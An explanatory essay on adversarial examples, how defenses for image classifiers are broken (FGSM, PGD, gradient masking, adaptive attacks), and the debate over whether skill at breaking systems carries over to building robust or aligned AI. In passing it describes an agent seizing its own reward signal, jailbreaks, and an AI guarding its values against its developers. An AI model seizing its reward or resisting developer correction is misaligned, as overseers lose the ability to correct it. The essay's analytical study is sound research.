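# Broken defenses in adversarial machine learning and what attack researchers contributed to robustness

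## Adversarial examples, defenses and the people who break them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories. Research on fooling learned filters goes back to at least 2004, but the subject took off in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks were highly vulnerable. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, uses a photograph of a tabby cat as an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier labels the original photograph correctly, with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the picture guacamole, with 99% confidence. Carlini concedes that this particular attack has no practical use, but people do have reasons to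 get past spam filters and malware detectors.

A defense is a change to a model, its training or the software around it that should make such attacks fail. Carlini says the field has produced over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Most of the proposed defenses that determined attackers examined did not work, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which defenses are proposed and then broken. The people who broke these defenses also wrote attacks for others to use, guidelines for testing, and defenses of their own. Whether their skill at breaking defenses carries over to building them is disputed, and much of the dispute is about definitions.

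### Robust against what

A claim of robustness is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, since without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

Most of the numbers in this field come from one threat model on one dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The attacker succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and may change every number, but none by more than 8/255, which is eight steps up or down on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and a limit on the largest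 single change is called an ℓ∞ bound.

Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and the defense in full. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key.

The 8/255 limit is meant to be small enough that the change never alters what the picture shows, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of defended models. That is mostly true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test in which a few people labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that its best model got wrong. They made mistakes too. If they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy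 on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. The realistic ceiling in this setting is therefore probably nearer 90% than 100%, though the study is tiny and rests on that assumption.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different complaint. It argues that pixel changes of 8/255 are so unrealistically strong that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on tiny images do not carry over to larger ones. The point about image size seems fair. The point about detection is weaker, because the standard attacks don't try to avoid a detector and a real attacker would. Carlini and colleagues admit that pixel budgets match real threats poorly but keep them, arguing that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker.

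### How an attack follows the gradient

Training a classifier starts with a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on picture x with true label y. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and then changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation, but keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the picture, and changes the picture to raise the loss. Carlini summarizes this by saying that anyone who can train a model can attack it.

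Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list of 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. The sign function replaces each number with +1 or −1, so each colour value moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss.

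A linear classifier shows why such small changes can alter a prediction. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the picture a cat if the score is positive. An attacker who wants a lower score reduces each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. A picture that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46, so the classifier no longer labels it a cat.

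Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a model can tolerate noise and still be vulnerable to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the budget ε stays the same. They also tested the attack on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with a much larger budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

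Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. These networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models, but it is only a rough guide for deep networks, where a gradient computed at the original picture can become inaccurate before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

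The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and look again after each. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y))]

- x(t) is the picture after t steps. The attacker starts from the original plus a random change within the budget.
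- ∇ₓL is the gradient at the current picture, which the attacker computes afresh at every step, and sign again keeps only its directions.
- α is the step size. Mądry and colleagues used 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
- Proj is the projection. If a colour value has strayed more than ε from where it started, Proj puts it back at the limit. Seven steps of 2/255 could move a value by 14/255, so this happens often.

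FGSM is the special case of PGD with one step, α equal to ε and no random start. The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model that they had trained on adversarial examples. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that FGSM was never meant as a strong test, and told researchers to stop using it as the only one.

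Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments rather than a proof, but later results have supported it fairly well.

### What a robustness figure measures

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, because with whole-number colour values a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 options for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 combinations. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (in practice, hopeless at scale) even for networks with a single layer. In ordinary use, robust accuracy therefore means the share of pictures that the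 model still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. This is an upper bound on the exact figure, so a better attack can only lower it.

A certified defense works from the other end. It comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no change within the budget alters the output, and the share of pictures with both a correct label and such a proof is a lower bound. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack figures come mainly from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another:

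| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry (*Adversarial Robustness Limits*) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Certified model | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The top entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The certified model has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within less than half a percentage point. For the model of Mądry and colleagues and for the top entry, true robust accuracy could be well below the reported figure. The middle column shows what the certified model sacrifices for that certainty. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only a specific list of pictures, which people tend to forget.

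An upper bound is only as good as the attack used to compute it, and some defenses make attacks fail without making the model any safer. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Defenses therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which someone designs against one particular defense after learning how it works. Carlini's talk describes a defense that had appeared at a leading security conference. The classifier scored 92% on normal pictures and close to 100% under the standard attack, even though an attack should not improve accuracy. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

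### One failure against none

For a single picture, the two sides have to establish different kinds of statement:

- Attack: there is at least one change within ε that makes the model wrong.
- Defense: for all changes within ε, the model is right.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* before reporting that they broke most of the defenses they examined. An attacker with ten bad ideas and one good one still succeeds, so a single gap is enough to defeat a defense. Testing with random inputs does not help the defender much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. The attacker also moves last, with access to the finished defense.

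A researcher with twenty successful breaks and one surviving defense might be equally good at attack and defense, because the two jobs are not equally hard. Comparing those counts therefore can't show whether people who break defenses are good at building them. A fairer test would compare defenses by people who had done attack work with defenses by people who had not.

The asymmetry is also strict only for individual pictures. Researchers grade a whole defense by its robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures it classifies correctly under attack, and one more misclassified picture out of 10,000 lowers that by a hundredth of a percentage point. They call a defense broken when its robust accuracy falls far below the claim.

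### The people

The same few researchers appear throughout this literature. Carlini has spent much of his career breaking defenses, often with David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley. Anish Athalye, then at MIT, led the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients with Carlini and Wagner. Florian Tramèr was joint first author, with Carlini and others, of the 2020 follow-up, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Nicolas Papernot published both an early attack and an early defense, defensive distillation, in 2016. Chawin Sitawarin is first author of a 2023 attack on classifiers that process their inputs before labelling them, with Carlini and Tramèr as co-authors.

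Other researchers are better known for building defenses or measuring robustness. Ian Goodfellow co-authored Szegedy's 2013 paper and then introduced FGSM. Aleksander Mądry of MIT led the 2017 work on PGD and on training models against it. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed one of the first certified defenses for neural networks, and Kolter taught the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* with Mądry. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen created AutoAttack with Francesco Croce and helped build RobustBench.

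Some of the same researchers build defenses and break them. Carlini, Athalye, Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry all co-wrote the 2019 evaluation guidelines, and Mądry worked with Tramèr and Carlini to break thirteen defenses in 2020. Because of this overlap, a count of papers overstates the number of independent cases.

### Who counts as an attacker, and what counts as success

An attack researcher, as defined here, is someone who had published an attack or broken a published defense before proposing the defense in question. Goodfellow qualifies when he proposes training on FGSM examples in 2014, because the 2013 work with Szegedy already contained an attack. Mądry is harder to classify, because the paper that made PGD the standard attack also proposed the defense, so it can't count as earlier attack work. A looser rule that included anyone who ever published an attack would include him, but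 the label would then distinguish few people, because a serious defense paper has to contain serious attacks and nearly everyone who built a serious defense would qualify.

A defense held if it kept most of its claimed robustness under published adaptive attacks within its threat model, or if it has a proof. The model of Mądry and colleagues meets this standard. They reported 45.8% robust accuracy, and RobustBench lists a model from the same paper at 44.04%. On the same leaderboard, a defense called k-winners-take-all scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a tuned version of the attack. Attacks outside the stated threat model do not count against a defense. Carlini and colleagues insist that if a defense claims to resist one kind of change, success with another kind is useful research but does not break the defense. A defense that nobody has seriously attacked counts as neither held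 nor broken.

Saying that a defense "held" is therefore a modest claim. At 44%, an attacker still succeeds on more than half of the pictures, and few people would deploy such a model where mistakes have serious consequences. No defense in the table above would meet a standard of "safe enough to rely on". If the standard didn't include adaptive attacks, dozens of defenses that were later broken would have counted as successes in the year they came out.

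Selection also affects the evidence. Attackers choose their targets, often defenses from prominent conferences with code they can run, so the published breaks over-represent defenses that somebody already suspected. RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense that its standard attacks cannot test reliably: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimization loop on each input. Its leaderboard therefore over-represents adversarially trained models.

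## The view that breaking systems is what qualifies a person to build them

The idea that people should break systems before they build them comes from cryptography. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (1998) addressed a memo to amateurs who had invented a cipher and wanted experts to look at it. He was seeing about two such designs a week and thought very few were secure. He wrote that anyone, from a complete beginner to the best cryptographer, can design a cipher he can't break himself, but that it is much harder to design one nobody else can break. The only way to test that, he argued, is for the best cryptographers to spend years trying to break it.

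Those cryptographers don't have time to examine every design, so Schneier thinks they should look at designs by people whose judgement they have some reason to trust. He told amateurs to earn that trust by breaking ciphers. They should start with ones that others have already broken, without looking at the answers, then break something new and publish the result, and only then design a cipher. His example is Twofish, a cipher he designed with colleagues. He says anyone could have come up with the design, and that its strength lies in the more than 1,000 hours the team spent analyzing it, which included breaking simplified versions and studying modifications. He thinks they could not have done that analysis, or had any confidence in it, unless everyone on the team had already broken many other ciphers.

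Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client without experience in breaking systems. The man called himself a designer, not an analyst, and hired Schneier's firm to do the analysis. The firm broke his cipher in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then a third version. The fourth survived the 40 hours the contract allowed, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off, because he now had a cipher without obvious flaws and a written analysis saying that experts had failed to break it.

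By 2006 Schneier had made this advice a requirement. He writes in *Schneier's Law* that when someone presents a system and says it is secure, the first thing to ask is who they are and what they have broken. A reader's comment on the post quotes a stricter rule from Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, who said he would never trust an encryption algorithm by someone who hadn't first spent a lot of time cracking codes.

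### From ciphers to AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where he works, brought this demand into AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The fullest statement is *AI safety mindset*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital that Yudkowsky and others edited. It recommends asking anyone who claims to be an AI safety expert which flaws they have found in proposed solutions, preferably flaws that a person can demonstrate and not just argue about.

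The page's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Because Hutter had specified AIXI formally, nobody could reply that he had meant something else. Hay's observation is a good break in Schneier's sense, though it did not include a design without the flaw.

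Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, a companion page, tells newcomers to expose flaws in existing solutions before they try to solve an entire problem. The main page gives a reason this should make someone a better builder. People are reluctant to search hard for faults in their own ideas, and a researcher who leaves that search to outsiders will keep producing ideas that fail. Practice at breaking other people's designs should make the search easier. This is plausible, but neither page offers evidence for it.

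### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional who argues his side. Coral uses "ordinary paranoia" for the ability to imagine attacks, including strange ones, and block each of them. The rarer and more demanding half of the security mindset, which Amber proposes to call "deep security", is the ability to design a system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible.

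Coral's example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys would add little, because an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest the same way. The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing that the system will accept as a password, so the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

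Coral also wants designers to write down the assumptions that remain, in terms that someone can check. "Nobody can guess the password" only restates the hope. A better version has two parts:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.
- No attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. At that limit the chance of guessing a given password is about 1 in 1,100.

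The limit on guesses depends on further assumptions. Suppose the system allows one guess per second on each connection, and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he can make at most 780 billion guesses, fewer than the trillion.

The same distinction applies to image classifiers. A defense that looks for traces of one known attack is an example of ordinary paranoia. The guarantee of a certified defense holds however the attacker searches, as long as the perturbation stays within the budget ε.

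Finding flaws is therefore not enough to make someone a good builder. Coral calls ordinary paranoia the easier half of the skill, and a list of breaks mostly demonstrates that half. She says that people without the full mindset always fail to build secure systems if the system is at all complex, and that even people with it sometimes fail. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she adds that a project to build a new kind of secure operating system needs about three experienced security professionals working full-time with real authority, one of them a cofounder, and can't rely on an adviser for the skill instead.

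"Always fail" is a very strong claim, and the dialogues support it with examples and professional experience, not with a count of cases. There is also no independent test for the deeper skill. Coral thinks people who have it can notice when others lack it, and that people with only ordinary paranoia would struggle to tell. Without such a test, it would be easy to decide after the fact that everyone whose system survived must have had the skill.

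### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone can design a system that they can't break themselves, so a designer's own failure to break it is weak evidence that it is secure.
2. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the problem. Schneier, in *Security in the Real World*, says that a thousand random people could test a product for a month and learn almost nothing about its security.
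3. Confidence therefore has to come from failed attacks by people who are good at attacking.
4. Outside experts examine only a few designs, so for most systems the designer does much of the attacking.
5. A record of breaks is the best public evidence that a designer is good at attacking.
6. A designer's claim that a system is secure therefore deserves little weight without such a record.

The first two premises seem right, and defenses against adversarial examples illustrate both. Step 4 is weaker. Schneier says that most good cryptographic systems became good through repeated breaking and fixing, and his example is IPSec, an internet security protocol that a committee designed in public while many others attacked it. His client went through the same cycle with one firm for a few days. The difference may be the amount of outside scrutiny. If so, not every designer has to be good at breaking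 things.

The conclusion is also about whom to believe. It doesn't directly say who can build, and people who repeat the argument often slide from one to the other. Two claims about building need to be kept apart:

- Breaking skill is necessary: people without it do not build systems that hold.
- Breaking skill is predictive: people with more of it build systems that hold more often.

Breaking skill can be necessary for building a defense that holds without being a good predictor of who will build one, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that 2 out of 100 experienced breakers build such a defense, and none of 1,000 other people do. Breaking skill could then be necessary, but an employer who hired a breaker would still have a 98% chance of hiring someone who fails. If 30% of breakers and 10% of everyone else succeeded, breaking skill would be quite a useful predictor but clearly not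 necessary.

In his memo, Schneier endorses the maxim that the only good algorithm designers are people who spent years analyzing existing designs, which implies that such experience is necessary. He later concedes that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, which leaves only the weaker claim that the experience predicts good design. Yudkowsky holds that it is necessary. Neither thinks that skill at breaking systems is sufficient, and *The Cult of Schneier* (2009) admits that even experts regularly get security wrong.

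*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests in which teams spent about two weeks writing software with security goals, such as a bank and a cash machine that had to communicate safely, and then about two weeks attacking each other's programs. Of the 141 teams that attacked, 115 had also built a program that passed the entry tests. After adjusting for team size and contest, those 115 found about four more security bugs per team than the other 26. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the real difference could be tiny. It may also exist because the teams that failed to qualify were weaker programmers.

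This result is about builders being better at breaking, but the view under discussion needs breakers to be better at building. The analysis of which programs were secure did not include breaking skill as a factor, and Parker and colleagues warn against assuming that good breakers will be good builders. The odds that someone found a security bug were about 11 times higher for programs in C or C++ than for programs in safer, statically typed languages. Several of the most successful teams relied on established cryptographic libraries, so an attacker would have had to break the library first. Coral recommends something similar, and a team can do it without having broken anything because the library's developers have already done the difficult part. Coral accepts this for simple systems. Her claim of necessity is about new kinds of system that have no standard parts, and most defenses against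 adversarial examples were new when their designers proposed them.

### Whether ciphers are a special case

An unnamed commenter on Arbital's page objects that the rule doesn't describe modern cryptography, except perhaps the design of ciphers, and doubts that it carries over to alignment. For a cipher, "we couldn't break it" is generally the best possible result, so it matters who tried. In most other areas, the commenter says, "we can say much more". Someone correctly replies that breaking a widely used system brings great prestige in computer security, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is about what evidence a designer can offer.

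The commenter has a good point about proofs. Much of modern cryptography works by reduction, in which a designer proves that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If the problem is too hard to solve, the protocol is secure. A reader can check the proof without knowing whether its author ever broke anything.

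But the hardness of the problem is usually an assumption. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, and people believe they can't partly because many capable mathematicians have tried and failed to find a way. In *New website* (2026), a cryptography professor describes an attempt to estimate how many hours people have spent attacking the problems behind public-key encryption. The estimate would have little purpose if those problems had been proved hard.

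A proof can also establish the wrong thing. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls a man who had a formula to prove about his operating system. Lipton showed him that it was a tautology, true whatever the system did. Arbital has a fictional example in which a builder proves that his program answers every wrong password with the same word. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can use these delays to work out the password character by character, and the proof, though valid, doesn't cover timing.

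The objection therefore succeeds against step 5 wherever a relevant proof exists, because the proof is better evidence than the designer's record. It is weaker against the claim that skill at breaking systems helps a builder, since someone has to notice what the proof leaves out. Most defenses against adversarial examples have no proof. Their designers, like the designers of ciphers, can report only that the attacks they tried did not work.

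### What each claim predicts

If the ability to break systems is necessary for building them, nobody without it should have built a defense that held. A single clear exception would refute this, but only under a fixed standard for "held". Otherwise a believer can say that somebody will eventually break the exception. Schneier's page *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) includes the general point that a new attack can show that a precaution is needed, but no observation can show that it isn't. A publication record is also an imperfect measure of skill, because some people who can break systems have never published an attack.

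If the predictive claim is right, defenses by attack researchers should withstand attacks more often than defenses by other people. But that comparison could be misleading. Defenses by well-known researchers attract more attacks, which makes them more likely to be broken. These researchers may also discard weak ideas before publishing, which would raise their success rate.

Schneier's argument most directly supports the prediction that people who are good at attacking will overestimate their own defenses less. The robust accuracy they report should therefore fall less under later attacks. This could be true even if their models were no more robust than anyone else's. Some of their defenses would then count as having held only because the original claims were modest and based on proper measurement.

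If Yudkowsky's version is right, defenses that block particular attacks should fail quickly even when an experienced attacker builds them, and defenses that depend on few assumptions should last longer, whoever builds them.

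## The view that skill at breaking says little about making AI safe

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, denies that training an AI to have good values is much like defending a computer. His essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answers a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky also said on the podcast that any fool can build a cipher he believes in, that the real experts show themselves by breaking existing ciphers, and that some of those people might go on to break AI systems. Pope objects to this way of finding experts.

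### Whether anyone can tell that something is broken

Pope thinks Yudkowsky's test works in computer security because people can easily check whether someone has broken a system and have established, if imperfect, ways to judge what the break means for the whole system. Alignment researchers mostly have neither. When someone publishes an experiment or an argument, everyone disagrees about how to interpret it.

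One of his examples dates from 2001, when Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then find that happiness rewarding. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts the plan would work, but he doesn't think this objection broke it, because it assumes that a trained agent tries to maximize its reward. He thinks rewards only strengthen the kinds of thinking that led to them, so the result depends on which rewards the agent received and what it was thinking beforehand. Nobody could settle that by examining Hibbard's proposal. Nick Hay's objection to AIXI was much clearer, because Hutter had defined AIXI as an agent that maximizes reward.

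Experiments don't always settle these disputes either. John Wentworth described "optimization demons", patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to sustain themselves and take over the search. A forum user called DaemonicSigil then built an artificial 16-dimensional case in which gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, produced one. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini tried 1,000 dimensions, still far fewer than any realistic network has, and got very different results. This weakly suggested that demons become less common as the number of dimensions grows, but people still disagreed about what it meant for real systems.

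*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* treats the same experiment as evidence that the security mindset may fit AI even less well as capabilities increase. One toy problem is weak evidence for that claim. The more useful point in that discussion is that critics should get credit only after demonstrating a failure, at least in a toy program.

People who break image classifiers easily meet that standard. They fix the picture, the correct label and the perturbation budget in advance, and anyone with the code can check that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Pope's objection is therefore weak against using broken defenses to find experts on classifier robustness, but much stronger against treating those people as experts on alignment. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to do what its developer forbade, are somewhere in between. Everyone can see that a jailbreak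 worked, but Pope disagrees with people who take it as proof that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can't align a model.

### How much change a network tolerates

Pope also argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be much use. He compares several changes that engineers can make to a trained network with rough equivalents elsewhere:

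| Change | Neural network | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two parts | Swapping nearby layers costs little performance | Swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense |
| Add or subtract parts | Adding the weight changes learned on several tasks gives one model all those skills | Adding random pieces to a cipher eventually lets an attacker in |
| Join two systems | Parts of different models can work together without retraining | Changing to a different encryption algorithm halfway through a message |
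| Make it bigger | A model twice the size usually trains well, and larger models learn faster | A rocket with fuel tanks twice the size explodes |

Password storage shows how much the order of steps can matter in security. A well-designed system adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so two people with the same password get different hashes. Pope points out that adding the salt after hashing makes the salt nearly useless. An attacker can then remove it, leaving an ordinary hash.

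These comparisons are good evidence that a network tolerates changes nobody chose in order to harm it, but they are little evidence of how it handles changes chosen by an attacker. Random noise barely affected the linear classifier described earlier, yet an attacker could reverse its answer with changes of the same size. A network can likewise keep working after its layers are swapped and still be easy to fool.

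Pope adds that most fields aren't like computer security, since otherwise more people would already have the security mindset. One commenter replied that lawmakers and economists need it too, because they have to consider how people will respond to rules and incentives. Pope's argument is weak in any case, because AI could be an exception even if most fields are unlike security.

### What 99% means without an opponent

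Pope's better reason for treating training differently is that usually nobody is searching for its flaws. Suppose a filter stops 99% of new attacks. An attacker who tries 100 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker can then reuse and share the attack that worked, so the filter soon stops almost nothing. But if a training method produces an AI with values compatible with ours 99% of the time, gradient descent won't change afterwards to make the method less effective. Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution.

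He thinks developers could get most of the way from 99% to 100%, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If each of three models had an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two were bad would be about 0.03%. However, models trained with the same method on similar data probably share many faults, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

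The risk also grows with the number of times developers use the method. Over 100 independent training runs, the chance of at least one bad model is again 63%, even without an opponent. A 99% success rate may be acceptable if developers can spot the bad model and discard it, but it is far from sufficient if a single undetected failure could be catastrophic.

Coral, in MIRI's dialogue, had already answered the point about opponents. She says optimization is what matters, because any force that systematically selects for unusual states can find ones the designer never imagined. Gradient descent is such a force, and it could favour mistakes in whatever measure of good behaviour the developers use, though whether it does so in practice is an empirical question.

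### The exchange over training and what it produces

Pope published the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and a commenter there objected that he had left out the AI itself. The commenter argued that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that an intelligent system obviously might do this. A method that works only because the model isn't thinking about it could stop working once the model is. The commenter therefore considered it an extremely basic skill to ask how an alignment proposal breaks, or what happens if the AI thinks about it.

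Pope concedes, as he had in his essay, that a misaligned AI would be an opponent against which the security mindset is appropriate. But he denies that this makes training adversarial, because the laws that govern training don't adapt to counter researchers, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with their work. He thinks researchers should look for methods that don't produce a hostile system in the first place, and believes they have made enormous progress on this, mostly by starting from large pretrained models. His example is the language model RoBERTa. With more pretraining, it began to generalize from a small set of later training examples by using linguistic rules instead of shortcuts.

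The commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. Training searches for a program that scores well on the loss function and data the developers chose, and some programs that score well would be opponents. The commenter expects most choices of loss and data that produce a capable AI to produce a misaligned one, so developers need the security mindset when they choose. Eli Tyre, another commenter, noted that "training is not thinking back" is a different claim from "the minds that training creates are not thinking back".

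The two sides now agree about training but disagree about how many of the available loss functions and datasets would produce an AI with good values, and neither offers a way to count them. RoBERTa's linguistic generalization is at best indirect evidence, since a model can understand what people want without being trained to act on it. The commenter's other point still holds after Pope's concession: asking how a proposal could fail is useful even without an opponent, as it is for bridge engineers.

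### People are not adversarially robust either

According to Pope, good values can't require perfect adversarial robustness, because people don't have it. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is unaligned. He thinks what matters is whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt its values, as most people would try very hard to avoid torture.

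Pope tested this on GPT-4 with an imagined scenario in which the model could turn off cameras to avoid a harmful input. In about 20% of trials, GPT-4 responded that it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it turned them off about half the time, or in roughly 40% of all trials, and its responses almost always included alerting hospital staff or security. Pope adjusted the scenario to get these answers, and a model that describes a sensible precaution might not take it. The result therefore shows only that GPT-4 could recognize the problem when someone described it.

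The LessWrong commenter also warned that an AI that protects its values from attackers may protect them from its developers too, which is bad if the values are wrong. The commenter doubts that people are a reassuring standard, because some of them may be about to build an AI that kills everyone by accident. That doubt makes ordinary human reliability look like a low standard for a system with much more power than a person, though it doesn't refute Pope's claim that values can be good without being perfectly robust.

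Pope also thinks the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. The commenter suggested he look into childproofing, but admitted that childproofing isn't necessarily about values.

### Finding one flaw and avoiding all of them

Another argument, which doesn't depend on whether training has an opponent, is that breaking and building take different abilities. An attacker needs to find only one failure and learns almost immediately whether an attempt worked, while a builder has to prevent every failure and may not learn of a mistake until someone else publishes it. Even a very good attack may not suggest a repair. Carlini's one-character change to an attack showed that a defense didn't work, but not how to train a better classifier.

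An excellent attacker could be a poor builder. Suppose a design has three flaws, and a researcher has a 50% chance of noticing each one independently. He has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one, which is all he needs to break the design. To secure it he has to find and fix all three, and his chance of finding them all is 12.5%.

The same numbers also show a weakness in the argument. If the researcher improves until he notices each flaw 90% of the time, his chance of succeeding as an attacker rises only from 87.5% to 99.9%, but his chance of finding all three flaws rises from 12.5% to 72.9%. Being good at noticing flaws therefore helps a builder a great deal. A long list of breaks is only a crude measure of this skill, because moderately good and excellent attackers both succeed most of the time against weak targets.

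How much skill at breaking defenses a builder personally needs depends on the method. Adversarial training requires a strong attack to generate the training examples, but a builder can use someone else's published attack. A certified defense requires a proof, and experience in writing attacks may not help much with that.

### What this view predicts

Pope's argument predicts very little about defenses for image classifiers. He accepts that people attack deployed systems, and that ChatGPT failed quickly against a clever user even though its ordinary conversations mostly went as its developer intended. He could still say that giving an AI good values is a different problem even if attack researchers built the best classifiers, and it wouldn't show he was right if they built the worst.

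Evidence about training would test Pope's view better. His view would be weaker if training regularly produced models that exploit mistakes in the system that scores them, because training would then have the same effect as an opponent searching for flaws. It would also be weaker if alignment methods that work on today's models failed on more capable ones. Pope expects existing methods to keep working, perhaps with some ordinary engineering.

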